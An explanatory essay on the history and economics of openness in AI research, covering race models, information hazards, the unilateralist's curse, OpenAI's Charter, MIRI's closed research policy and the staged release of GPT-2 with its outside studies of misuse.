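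Developers could reduce enmity more directly by promising to share the profits. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) added such a promise to the 2013 model. Suppose all firms pledge half of any enormous profit to good causes, and each firm considers a donation to those causes 40% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 1 then falls to 0.5/(1 − 0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.63, and a leader with a lead of 0.3 raises its safety from 0.3 to 0.48. This kind of openness shares the benefits, while the algorithms can stay secret. The promise also has to be credible, but Bova and colleagues acknowledged that a winner might become powerful enough to disrupt the courts that should enforce it.

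### What competitors know about one another

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised that information made the race more dangerous. With a μ of 2 and an enmity of 1, two teams run no risk if they don't know either team's capability, but the risk rises to 42% if they know both. In three races out of four, the two capabilities are less than 1 apart, and a leading team that knows this lowers its safety to keep the other from overtaking it. In the remaining race, the leader is far enough ahead to choose complete safety, but it would have done so without the information too. They called this an information hazard, a risk that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom later cited the result as a reason for caution about publishing capabilities, even when the announcement contains nothing that helps anyone build AI.

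The result is less general than it sounds. In the 2013 model, risk is always lowest when no team knows any team's capabilities, including its own, but real laboratories know something about their own abilities. For them, the more relevant comparison is between publishing every team's capabilities and each team knowing only its own. Which is safer depends on the model's parameters. With two teams, a μ of 1 and an enmity of 0.5, publishing lowers the risk from 56% to 42%.

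It also depends on the assumption that the team with the best score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, allowed for luck. In their model, a small lead makes a competitor only somewhat more likely to win, and a number called decisiveness sets how much more likely. With a lead of 0.3, the chance of winning is 57% at a decisiveness of 1 and 95% at a decisiveness of 10. They found that public information is more dangerous than private information only when decisiveness is high. Otherwise, the benefit of competitors discovering that they are far apart, which gives them less reason to hurry, outweighs the harm of discovering that they are close. Research towards a machine that nobody knows how to build probably involves a lot of luck, so the finding weakens the case against publishing capabilities.

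Ignorance of a rival's progress did harm in the race for the atomic bomb. Emery-Xu and colleagues recount that the physicist Edward Teller feared a nuclear reaction might ignite the atmosphere and wanted more time for calculations and tests. The American government pressed on partly because it did not know how far Germany had got. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

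In the 2013 model, teams also choose their safety once and cannot react to one another afterwards. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can speed up, slow down or stop at any time. Safety research advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the better of the two systems gets ahead of it. If the risk is low, both firms race. If it is high, permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium, and the firms can keep pace with safety research instead. At intermediate risk, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. In one example of this intermediate case, a firm with a small lead faces a competitor that will never slow down. The leading firm gets a payoff of 0.3448 if it races at once and 0.3396 if it slows down for a while, so it races, although both firms would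 do better if both held back.

Secrecy about progress makes it harder for firms to hold back to the pace of safety research. Suppose that pace is half the firms' top speed, and each firm sees the other's progress only after six months. If one firm secretly goes at full speed while the other holds back, it gains a lead worth three months of full-speed work before the other can respond. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that firms could benefit from letting independent evaluators track their internal progress. AI leaders were already discussing a slowdown when Fudenberg and Koh wrote. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for slower development so that safety research could catch up, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support.

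Fudenberg and Koh's model also weakens Bostrom's claim that a leader needs a large lead to pause. When the danger is great enough, the leader in their model can stop, let the other firm catch up and then keep pace with it. But the model has only two firms, and both understand the risk equally well. *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by the same economists, describes firms that would want to stop if and only if their competitors stopped. Bostrom feared a race with more competitors, in which at least one thinks the danger is small and carries on. Seeing that competitor's progress will only confirm to the leader that it would lose its lead by pausing.

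Developers who are behind may be the reckless ones. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race between states. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, it found that a wider gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high. Bostrom's assumption that narrower gaps are more dangerous can therefore fail among bitter enemies. An experiment with human players, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), also found that unsafe choices depended on a player's position in the race and on what competitors had done. Players' general willingness to take risks did not significantly predict their later choices. These findings came from exploratory analyses of a simplified game, so they are only suggestive, but they raise the possibility that sharing research with a desperate competitor could make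 it less reckless.

### Ideas and computing power

Openness also affects who is likely to win. If every developer has to make all the discoveries itself, large groups have an advantage out of proportion to their size. Bostrom illustrated this in a note with a model he described as too simple to be realistic. In the model, building AI takes k key ideas, and each researcher finds each idea at a rate of r per year. After y years, a lone researcher has found a given idea with probability p = 1 − e^(−ry), where e is the mathematical constant (about 2.718), not enmity. A group of n researchers working together has found it with probability q = 1 − e^(−rny). Since AI needs all k ideas, the group is (q/p)^k times as likely to have succeeded as the lone researcher.

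If ry is 0.1 and n is 10, the lone researcher has a 9.5% chance of finding a given idea, and the group has a 63% chance. If building AI requires one idea, the group is about 6.6 times as likely to succeed as the lone researcher. If it requires three ideas, the group is 293 times as likely, and if it requires five, about 12,900 times. With five ideas, the group has a 10% chance of building AI in the period, while the lone researcher has less than one chance in 100,000.

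Publication removes most of this advantage. Suppose building AI takes three ideas, and the group of ten is competing with a hundred people who each work alone. If nobody publishes, the group has a 25% chance of finding all three ideas, and there is only about an 8% chance that at least one of the hundred does. If everybody publishes and only the last idea is missing, each of the 110 researchers is equally likely to find it first, so there is a ten in eleven chance that one of the hundred does. If enough computing power is already available and a final idea sets off a hard takeoff, openness makes it more likely that a very small group gains control of the future. OpenAI's founders wanted openness to prevent that kind of concentration of power.

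The result reverses if computing power is the bottleneck. If everybody knew how to build AI but training it took 10,000 processors for a year, somebody with ten processors would need a thousand years, while a large company might need a few months. Bostrom thought that a company or small group was less likely to obtain most of the world's computing power than to make a decisive discovery by itself. Computing power is spread over many countries, people with money can buy it, and governments can control it to some extent. Openness would therefore give influence over the future to those who already have wealth and political power. People might prefer that if they trust existing governments and elites more than whichever laboratory happens to make the discovery first.

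Bostrom did not know which bottleneck would apply, so he drew no conclusion about whether openness would strengthen or weaken those already in power. Andrej Karpathy assumed the bottleneck was computing power when he warned Musk in 2018 that Google could copy OpenAI's published advances and use them at scale.

The first step in Bostrom's argument, that openness narrows the gaps between developers, also depends on what limits progress. If the main limit is computing power, publishing algorithms narrows the gaps less, and a developer with far more machines than its rivals may still be able to pause. Several rich companies with similar machines would be in a close race anyway, although publication could remove any lead one of them had in ideas. Bostrom's warning is strongest if ideas are scarce, as most researchers believed when he wrote.

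### Speed, and whose lives count

Sharing research may also bring advanced AI sooner, though Bostrom expected this effect to be modest. Releasing existing work helps people apply it, but much of it was already public. For new research, openness reduces duplicated effort and saves inventors from negotiating over other people's patents. Companies would still have some reason to invest in research if they could not keep it secret, because doing research teaches their staff to use other people's ideas and because competitors need time to copy an invention. But Bostrom also cited an economic model by Saint-Paul in which a philanthropist who gives inventions away discourages so much commercial research that growth slows. His best guess was that a laboratory that chooses to share speeds up progress somewhat, especially if it works on theory.

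The idea-count model gives a much larger effect. In the example with 110 researchers, the chance that somebody finds all three ideas is about 31% if nobody shares and over 99% if everybody does. But these figures compare complete secrecy with complete sharing. AI researchers in 2016 already published a great deal, so a little more openness would have had a much smaller effect.

Bostrom welcomed faster progress in the near term. About 1.2 million people a year were dying in road accidents, and AI drivers could eventually prevent most of those deaths. Free software would also reach people who could not pay for it, if they had the hardware and skill to use it. He expected job losses like those from earlier automation, but much larger economic gains. He would have made an exception for the code of autonomous weapons, but most basic research has so many uses that a laboratory cannot publish it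 for harmless uses alone.

In the long term, faster progress leaves less time to solve the control problem. Bostrom argued that safety researchers would probably share their work anyway, so extra openness would speed up the rest of AI more than safety. He also thought the safety field was probably growing faster than AI research as a whole, which was a reason to give it time to catch up. But an earlier superintelligence might prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. He considered all these effects weaker than the loss of the option to pause, because he did not expect openness to change the date of superintelligence much.

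The date matters more to someone who cares mainly about people alive today. Bostrom returned to this view in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), where he compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, and counts only the interests of existing people. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and that with it their risk of death would stay as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. On these assumptions, launching increases their expected lifespan if the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

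This figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%. The figure also compares building superintelligence with never building it, which is an extreme alternative. When Bostrom lets people wait for safer methods, the best delay is usually a few years at most, though it can be longer if the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. In a forum version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he cautioned that he had left out other important factors, including the view that future generations count equally. The mathematician Olle Häggström replied in *full speed ahead* that he found the paper's position "abhorrent" in the present circumstances. Häggström, then 58, was one of the existing people whose interests Bostrom had counted, and he feared that the race would kill him before he was 65.

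Even if only people alive today count, a small gain in speed justifies very little extra risk of extinction. Bostrom puts the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. If openness brought superintelligence forward by a month, and superintelligence then prevented every death, it would save about 5 million people. But the world has about 8 billion people, so if openness also raised the chance of extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points, it would, on average, kill more of them than it saved. If Bostrom was right in 2016 that openness speeds AI up only modestly, even people who care only about the present generation should pay close attention to how openness affects the race.

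People alive today may also want the leader to be able to pause. In 2026, Bostrom found that, under many of the assumptions he tried, existing people do best if developers move quickly until they have a powerful system and then wait briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He had argued in 2016 that openness could remove the chance to wait at that stage. But he had also written that people alive today might reasonably prefer a close race, because it could spread the benefits more widely. Someone who prefers a close race for this reason must weigh a better chance of sharing in the benefits against a worse chance that the leader can pause in time.

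## The move from open publication to case-by-case disclosure, 2016–2018

Bostrom feared that openness would leave a leading developer no time to finish its safety work. That fear concerns the last stage of the race to build advanced AI, and in 2016 nobody knew how to build it. Bostrom therefore allowed that early openness might do very little harm. If advanced AI is still far off, the results a laboratory publishes now would probably have spread to everyone by the last stage anyway. For example, a competitor that needs three years to discover an idea on its own will have it by the end of a twenty-year race whether or not the laboratory publishes it, but will have it by the end of a two-year race only if the laboratory does.

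In an email of January 2016, Sutskever suggested that a laboratory could publish freely at first and become secretive when dangerous systems were close. Over the next three years, several organisations concerned with AI risk moved from this plan towards deciding case by case which results to publish, for different reasons.

### Promises that a laboratory can take back

Bostrom saw a serious drawback to the plan. People favoured openness largely because they hoped it would stop anyone from monopolising advanced AI. But a laboratory that is free to stop sharing its work can do so just when a monopoly becomes possible, so its early openness "cannot serve as a credible commitment to share the fruits of advanced AI".

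A laboratory could make its promise credible by giving up the freedom to stop publishing. Bostrom thought this might happen if developers made commitments they could not easily escape, or if a culture of openness developed. But the laboratory would then have to keep publishing in the last stage, when publication does most to erase a careful developer's lead. It could avoid part of this problem by binding itself to share its profits while remaining free to decide what research to publish.

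Bostrom added in a note that changing policy might be easier in one direction than the other. If a closed laboratory can open more easily than an open one can close, starting open gives up a valuable option. This is clearly true of a single result, which a laboratory can publish at any time but cannot take back once others have copied it. It is less clear for a whole organisation. Researchers who joined to publish may resist secrecy, but the managers of a secretive laboratory may also keep finding reasons to delay opening.

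Open Philanthropy was reassured that OpenAI might keep some things secret. In *OpenAI — General Support* (2017), which explained its $30 million grant to OpenAI, Open Philanthropy wrote that it had disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis at the launch on distributing AI broadly. It thought broad distribution might reduce the risks, but might also increase them if institutions needed to keep major breakthroughs secure to prevent misuse or accidents. OpenAI had since written on its website that in the long term it expected to create "formal processes for keeping technologies private when there are safety concerns", and Open Philanthropy was no longer aware of any clear disagreement. OpenAI had also promised on its website not to "keep information private for private benefit", which would rule out secrecy for commercial reasons.

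Open Philanthropy mentioned no condition about publishing. Karnofsky planned to use his seat on OpenAI's board to encourage alignment research, policy analysis and basic research, and the questions Open Philanthropy set for later reviews did not cover openness. Its explanation was not a detached assessment, because OpenAI's staff reviewed it before publication and Karnofsky shared a house with two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy.

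### Information hazards

A laboratory deciding which results to keep private has to know how true information can do harm. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) distinguished several ways this can happen. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea whose details a skilled person can work out alone, and sometimes just learning that something is possible is enough. An attention hazard comes from pointing out something already public that an enemy might otherwise have overlooked.

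Code and weights are like a pathogen's genetic sequence, because whoever receives them can use them directly. If the danger lies in the idea, withholding the code only delays the harm. A laboratory that announces a dangerous system but refuses to release it also tells everyone that such a system is possible and perhaps worth copying. Bostrom warned that clumsy secrecy can backfire in this way. His example was Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a book he called rather dull, which became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

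Bostrom also described how military research can make the leading country less secure. Suppose a country cannot keep its weapons secret long enough to stay more than about one generation ahead of its enemy. If it hurries through five generations, its enemy will soon have four of them, and the country will have the same lead as before, but wars will be more destructive. An AI laboratory that cannot keep secrets for long is in a similar position, so what it chooses to research matters as well as what it chooses to publish.

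Bostrom listed hazards without estimating how common or serious they were, and he did not conclude that people should generally keep more secrets. He thought that in many cases the best response was to carry on as if the hazard did not exist, and that people may produce and share too little information even after counting the harm. He also quoted Arthur Kantrowitz's argument about national security secrecy, that insiders whose power comes mainly from access to secrets easily come to believe that publication is dangerous. The same could happen in an AI laboratory if the staff who judge a result too dangerous to publish also benefit from keeping it secret.

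### When any laboratory can publish alone

Laboratories that decide separately what to release can release too much, even if all of them are honest and want only the common good. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) showed that when any one of several people can take a step that affects them all, and each acts on personal judgement, someone will take it more often than is best.

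Suppose five laboratories have built the same program, and releasing it would do more harm than good, with a true value of −2. Their estimates of that value contain independent errors and come out at −5, −3, −2, −1 and +1. The average is right, but the laboratory that estimated +1 releases the program, so it becomes public even though the other four kept it private. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) begins with a similar problem in auctions, where the winner may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

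The size of the effect depends on how many laboratories must agree. In the table, each of the five laboratories is assumed to have a 10% chance of misjudging a release, whether harmful or beneficial.

| Laboratories that must approve | Chance that a harmful release goes ahead | Chance that a beneficial release goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five | 41% | Over 99.9% |
| At least three of five | 0.9% | 99.1% |
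| All five | 0.001% | 59% |

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" to discourage people from acting alone in such cases. In this example, a majority vote prevents nearly all the harmful releases and blocks very few beneficial ones. If release required unanimity, the most pessimistic laboratory would block 41% of the beneficial releases.

These figures hold only if the laboratories' errors are independent. AI researchers read the same papers and share many assumptions, and if all five laboratories always made the same mistake, a harmful release would go ahead 10% of the time under any of the three rules. A laboratory's silence is also poor evidence if the laboratory has never considered the release. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* points out that Bostrom and colleagues conceded that the historical record does not support their principle. That is a good reason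 not to apply the principle to ordinary research, but it matters less for a release that could do irreversible, large-scale damage, because history contains few such cases.

### Helping Google for free

On 31 January 2018, Andrej Karpathy warned Musk that OpenAI might be helping Google "for free" by publishing. This was a reason for closing that had nothing to do with dangerous uses. The GitHub user sdan (2024) posted a copy of the email, with the sender's name hidden, that includes his reasoning. Karpathy believed that progress came mainly from computing power, data and infrastructure, and that the core algorithms had changed little since the 1990s, so a better algorithm would achieve little without scale.

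On this view, a new idea is worth most to the organization with the most computers to use it on. An improvement that cuts training costs by 10% saves $10 million for a company that spends $100 million on training, but only $100,000 for a laboratory that spends $1 million. The smaller laboratory may fall further behind even if it paid for the research.

Karpathy considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company, but thought the most promising option was to attach it to Tesla, Musk's car company, which would be OpenAI's "cash cow". He did not recommend secrecy. Musk forwarded the email to Sutskever and Brockman within hours and called it "exactly right". His covering note was about Tesla and money, so it is weak evidence that he wanted OpenAI to stop publishing.

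Competition and safety are reasons to withhold different things. A laboratory worried about misuse would withhold a program that imitates people's voices, even if Google had no use for it, and publish a harmless way to train networks faster, while a laboratory worried about competition from Google would do the reverse. The two reasons become hard to separate when somebody thinks a competitor's victory would itself be a disaster, as Musk thought about DeepMind, because that person can honestly describe almost any commercial secret as a safety measure.

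### Proposals borrowed from computer security

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., February 2018) asked whether researchers should delay or withhold some findings for security reasons. Its 26 authors included three people from OpenAI, and it grew out of a workshop in Oxford a year earlier. The paper considered only deliberate harm using technology that already existed or was plausible within five years, and it left out races between developers. Its case for caution therefore did not depend on a hard takeoff or on superintelligence.

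Brundage and colleagues suggested that researchers in sensitive areas assess the risks of everyone having a new capability before deciding how much to publish. The options range from a vague description of the achievement, through pseudocode (an outline of the program that a computer cannot run), to source code, trained models and tutorials. The more a researcher shares, the less skill and computing power somebody else needs to copy the result. Unlike Bostrom and Krakovna, Brundage and colleagues included trained models in this range.

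Their example of a result that might be too risky to publish in full was software that imitates a particular person's voice. Criminals could use it for fraud, but security researchers could also use it to test defences.

A developer could also let people use a system without giving them a copy. Under what Brundage and colleagues called central access licensing, the program stays on the provider's computers and customers send it requests. The provider can limit how fast anyone uses it and forbid harmful uses. This is the policy of open products that OpenAI's founders had mixed with open science. However, outsiders may be able to reconstruct a system by studying its answers, and the arrangement gives the provider a great deal of power. Some people at the workshop thought such concentration of power was the biggest threat from AI.

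Another possibility was to share dangerous results only with organisations that had good security and perhaps agreed to random inspections. The developer would publish if these organisations found that wider release would do no harm. This would give outsiders some chance to find mistakes and make the release depend less on one laboratory's judgement.

Brundage and colleagues offered all of this as questions for further research, because they thought openness had clear benefits. They did not expect limits on releasing code to work completely, since some researchers would ignore them and well-funded attackers could steal what they wanted. But they expected a combination of measures, including more careful disclosure, to reduce the risk from less capable attackers.

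The comparison with computer security also has a limit. A researcher who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and delays publication so the maker can fix it. No single company can change the public's habit of trusting a familiar voice, so delaying the release of a voice imitator helps only if banks, newspapers and others use the time to prepare.

Brundage and colleagues warned that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse" for unnecessary secrecy, for instance when the real motive is to compete with other companies. They wanted anyone adopting new restrictions to explain them publicly. Public explanations would make restrictions easier to challenge, but an organisation with two motives could still disclose only the more respectable one.

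### OpenAI's Charter

OpenAI took a position close to Bostrom's advice in its Charter of April 2018. It wrote that it was publishing most of its research, but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" and that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important.

OpenAI did not define a safety or security concern, and the Charter contains no procedure for identifying one. The Charter also omits the earlier promise not to keep information private for private benefit. OpenAI wrote that it would need substantial resources and had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities". Both needs gave it a reason to keep valuable results private, though it did not connect them with publishing. It is unknown whether competition influenced the sentence about publishing, but the wording would have allowed OpenAI to withhold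 a result for both safety and competitive reasons and mention only safety. OpenAI first withheld a major model the following February, with GPT-2.

The Charter also promises that if a careful project that shared OpenAI's values came close to building general AI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. The promise was meant to reduce racing directly. Competitors who believed it would have less reason to hurry, even if nobody published any code.

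Dario Amodei, who worked at OpenAI before he headed Anthropic, had argued for the promise and made it his main safety demand during the 2019 negotiations over Microsoft's investment. As the deal closed, he discovered that Microsoft could veto any such merger, according to Tech Brew's summary of reporting by The New Yorker. Bostrom's objection to reversible openness applies here too, because competitors could not rely on help that an investor could forbid.

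### MIRI's closed research

In November 2018, Nate Soares announced a much stricter policy in MIRI's *2018 Update: Our New Research Directions*. Most of the institute's results would be "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that staff would keep them internal unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. OpenAI still published most of its research and withheld a result only when it had a reason to.

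This was surprising because MIRI worked on making AI safe, and Bostrom and OpenAI both wanted people to share that kind of research, though Bostrom wanted this only if the research did not reveal too much else. Soares thought it was very hard to know in advance what else an insight might reveal, and gave two examples from mathematics. Interval arithmetic calculates an upper and a lower limit for each result, which shows how large the error could be but does not make a computer faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, MIRI should spread them widely. Probability theory cannot sort photographs of cats by itself, but it was central to discovering machine-learning methods that can. A theory of how to direct an AI reliably might likewise help people build more powerful AI.

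Soares and Bostrom reached nearly opposite conclusions about how the timing of advanced AI affected the risk of publishing. Bostrom thought publishing was safest when advanced AI was far off, because competitors would learn the results anyway. Soares worried more about publishing if AI was far off, because other researchers would have more time to use MIRI's ideas to build powerful systems. If existing methods were already close to general AI, MIRI's theories would have little time to influence them. The two views are compatible if they apply to different research. Several laboratories were working on deep learning and would probably have found one another's results, but few people were looking for what MIRI hoped to find.

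Some of MIRI's reasons had little to do with danger. Soares wrote that explaining half-formed ideas took time and that few outsiders used them. He also reported that researchers avoided certain thoughts when they expected to publish, because they did not yet know whether those thoughts were dangerous. They said they could think more freely at retreats where everyone knew the discussions would stay private. These reports came from people who already favoured closed work, and MIRI gave no comparison of what they produced in each setting.

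MIRI expected the policy to make it harder to recruit researchers, raise money, help others in the field and get useful criticism. These drawbacks had kept it from restricting publication earlier, but by 2018 it had more money and was less interested in persuading the wider field. The loss of criticism may be the most serious drawback, because safety work already gets little feedback, as Bostrom had noted, and gets even less when almost nobody is allowed to read it.

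MIRI could keep its own ideas private for some time, since few others were likely to publish them first. OpenAI used the same methods as its competitors, so it could delay the spread of a result only until one of them found and published it.

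## What OpenAI withheld with GPT-2 and what the staged release found

OpenAI had warned in its Charter that safety concerns would lead it to publish less. On 14 February 2019 it announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version. Seven people signed *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the post explaining the decision. One was Ilya Sutskever, who had told the other founders in 2016 that they should become less open as they came closer to building AI. Another was Miles Brundage, who had been lead author on the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI.

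### A model that predicts the next word

GPT-2 predicts the next word in a text. After "She put the kettle on to make some", a good model gives "tea" a high probability, "coffee" a lower one and "gravel" almost none. To generate a longer passage, a short program picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until it has a page or more.

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. To filter out junk, it used only pages linked from the discussion site Reddit with at least three points of approval, a sign that somebody had found the link worthwhile. The full model has about 1.5 billion weights, or parameters, more than ten times as many as its predecessor, GPT, and was trained on more than ten times as much data. OpenAI described GPT-2 as a direct scale-up of GPT, which fits Karpathy's view a year earlier that progress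 came mainly from scale and not from new algorithms.

GPT-2 could handle a surprising range of tasks. In a test of working out what a pronoun refers to when grammar alone is not enough to tell, it got 70.7% right without any training for the test. The previous record was 63.7%, and people get more than 92%. GPT-2 could also answer questions, summarise and translate a little, though much worse than systems built for those tasks.

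GPT-2 produced reasonable text in about half of its attempts on subjects that came up often in its training text, such as Brexit, but it could do badly on technical subjects. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI chose the samples in its announcement by hand, but believed they were "not too unrepresentative".

### What OpenAI published and what it kept

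In February OpenAI released a technical paper, a small version of the model with 124 million weights, and the code for generating text with it. It withheld the weights of the larger versions, the training code and the training data. (It first gave the sizes of the two smaller versions as 117 and 345 million, and later as 124 and 355 million. They are the same models.)

OpenAI published the method behind GPT-2 and withheld mainly the trained weights, which Bostrom and Krakovna had not listed as a separate thing to share three years earlier. In the terms of Bostrom's work on information hazards, outsiders got the idea but not the details, so a competent team with enough computing power could work out the rest. OpenAI acknowledged this and hoped only to limit how many organisations could copy the model at first, and to give the field more time to discuss the implications. It left the ideas public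 because they were so central to AI research that controlling them would slow down the whole field.

OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use such models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale". Its examples were misleading news articles, impersonation, faked or abusive posts on social media, and spam. People were already doing all of this by hand, and OpenAI worried that a machine would make it cheaper. OpenAI called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote, "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

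Newspapers were less tentative. The day after the announcement, Cockburn (2019), in *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators*, attributed the best-known phrase about GPT-2, "too dangerous to release", to OpenAI, whose post does not contain it. The headline of BetaNews' *Fake news* used the milder "may be too dangerous to be released". The article also quoted a reason closer to the post from Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director. Clark said that when nobody can anticipate everything a model can do, "you have to prod it", and that many people outside OpenAI were better at imagining malicious uses. His argument supports caution under uncertainty, but it also supports letting more outsiders examine the model, which OpenAI had just made harder.

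The Next Web still used the "too dangerous" label when it announced the release of the full model in *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release* (2019) with the words "It's out now". In another article, it blamed headlines for the public's belief that OpenAI had built something too dangerous to release. OpenAI had claimed less than that, but such headlines were predictable after it announced a powerful text generator and withheld the full model.

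In March 2025 OpenAI gave a different account of its motives. It wrote that it had treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" because it then expected general AI to arrive in a sudden leap, and that the sensible way to prepare was to practise on weak systems. *OpenAI's ex-policy lead accuses the company of 'rewriting' its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Brundage, who had left the company by then, replied that none of the caution depended on this assumption. The 2019 post supports him, since all the dangers it describes are ordinary misuse of an existing tool. But OpenAI did mean the decision partly as practice. In August 2019 Clark told MIT Technology Review that anyone who succeeded in building general AI would need many historical examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that OpenAI was creating its own.

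### Four releases in nine months

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it adopted a staged release plan, in which a developer publishes successively larger versions of a model, with time between them to study use and misuse. In November OpenAI nevertheless referred to its "original staged release plan".

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Published with it | What could affect the next step |
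|---|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Paper, code for generating text | Not stated |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions, part of the training data, a simple detector | Research on bias, detection and misuse |
| August | 774 million | A report on the release, a legal agreement for sharing models | A partner's findings, or misuse of this version |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, an updated report | Final release |

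OpenAI used the first pause, before the May release, to discuss how easily people could get coherent text from each model size, how much human help this took, what good uses there were and how soon others would publish something similar. It judged that many groups could already train a model like the 355-million-parameter version, so withholding it would achieve little.

During the second pause, OpenAI gave outside researchers access to the two larger versions. In August it named four partners. Cornell University was studying whether people believe synthetic news, and the Middlebury Institute of International Studies was studying how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon was testing the model for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin was studying whether detectors still work after someone retrains GPT-2 on a specialised subject. The third pause gave the partners more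 time and let OpenAI watch what people did with the 774-million-parameter version.

OpenAI never stated how bad a finding would have to be to stop the next release. In August it planned to publish the full model in a few months, but thought it "plausible" that a partner's results or malicious use could change the plan. Outsiders therefore couldn't tell whether a given result should stop the release, and OpenAI could interpret any result as it liked. Its reasons for the last pause had also changed by the time the pause ended. Although others had released larger language models since August, OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

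Bommasani and colleagues wrote that the delay was meant to allow time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adjust. As an improvement, they suggested that a neutral board choose who gets early access. When the developer chooses, researchers may fear losing access if they publish something unflattering. None of the GPT-2 partners is known to have held anything back, but OpenAI chose them and decided what their findings meant for the release.

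A staged release also works only if the unreleased weights stay secret. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. Its developer first let people use it only on hosted computers, but the weights leaked 12 days later.

### Whether readers believed the text

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell ran the most informative of the partner studies, *All the News that's Fit to Fabricate*, which examined synthetic news. Its 2020 methods appendix describes three sets of experiments with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online job market.

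In the first, they gave GPT-2 the first sentence or two of a New York Times article about North Korea's protest at the American seizure of a cargo ship, and the model wrote the rest. About 125 people read each story in the first round, in July 2019. In one group, 72% found the synthetic story credible, compared with 83% of those who read the real article. With groups of that size, the eleven-point gap has a margin of error of about ten points.

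The comparison favored the model in two ways. Every synthetic story began with one or two paragraphs by the real journalist. Kreps and McCain also chose the most convincing outputs, to imitate a propagandist with time to spare. But the selection seems to have been less strict than they describe. The appendix mentions two mistakes as grounds for rejecting a story: a congressman who chairs a committee that does not exist, and a claim that "DPRK" is the initials of Kim Jong Un's father. Both mistakes appear in stories that the appendix lists as shown to readers. If people found such stories credible, they may have been reading quickly, and the survey may have measured their inattention as much as the model's skill.

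The last experiment, in mid-October 2019, removed the human selection. OpenAI helped to generate 300 stories with each of three versions, and a simple program removed advertisements and unfinished sentences. Around 200 people per version each read a different story and rated how credible, believable, accurate and clear it was. OpenAI reported these credibility scores out of 10:

| Version | Credibility score | Change from the version before |
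|---|---|---|
| 355 million | 6.07 | |
| 774 million | 6.72 | +0.65 |
| 1.5 billion | 6.91 | +0.19 |

A statistical test of the whole spread of ratings found a clear difference between the 355-million version and both larger ones, but none between the larger two. OpenAI wrote that the small final increase made it more inclined to release the full model. This argument is about marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools already make possible, and it is sound for the last step taken alone. But the largest increase had come at the previous step, and OpenAI had released the 774-million version about two months before this survey measured it. A developer who compares each version only with the one before can also add a lot of risk in total through small steps that each look harmless.

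About 60% of the readers had a college degree, compared with roughly a third of Americans, and about half were Democrats. In another of the Cornell experiments, college graduates and Democrats were harder to fool than other readers, so a representative sample might have given GPT-2 higher scores.

People can find a story credible without changing their minds. The other experiment used stories about migrants at the Mexican border, which the full model had generated by continuing the opening sentences of reports by the Huffington Post, the Associated Press and Fox News. Republicans strongly supported a border wall and Democrats opposed it, whichever story they had read and whether or not it carried a warning that it might be false. Opinions on the wall were unusually fixed in those years, so this result proves little about less familiar subjects, but it does mean that the credibility scores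 cannot be used to measure political harm.

### Extremist text and the limits of detectors

Researchers at Middlebury's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned versions of GPT-2, training them a little further on writing from four ideologies: white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism. The models produced synthetic propaganda for each. Fine-tuning needs the weights, so the experiment demonstrates a risk specific to releasing them. A provider that keeps the model on its own computers can refuse requests for this kind of training.

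The experiment showed that this misuse was possible. It did not show whether the misuse would matter, which depends on questions such as whether extremist groups are short of writers and whether anyone would join one after reading machine-written propaganda. Detection methods were not very accurate on the synthetic propaganda, but the researchers thought these methods could still give an expert reasonable grounds to suspect that someone was generating it.

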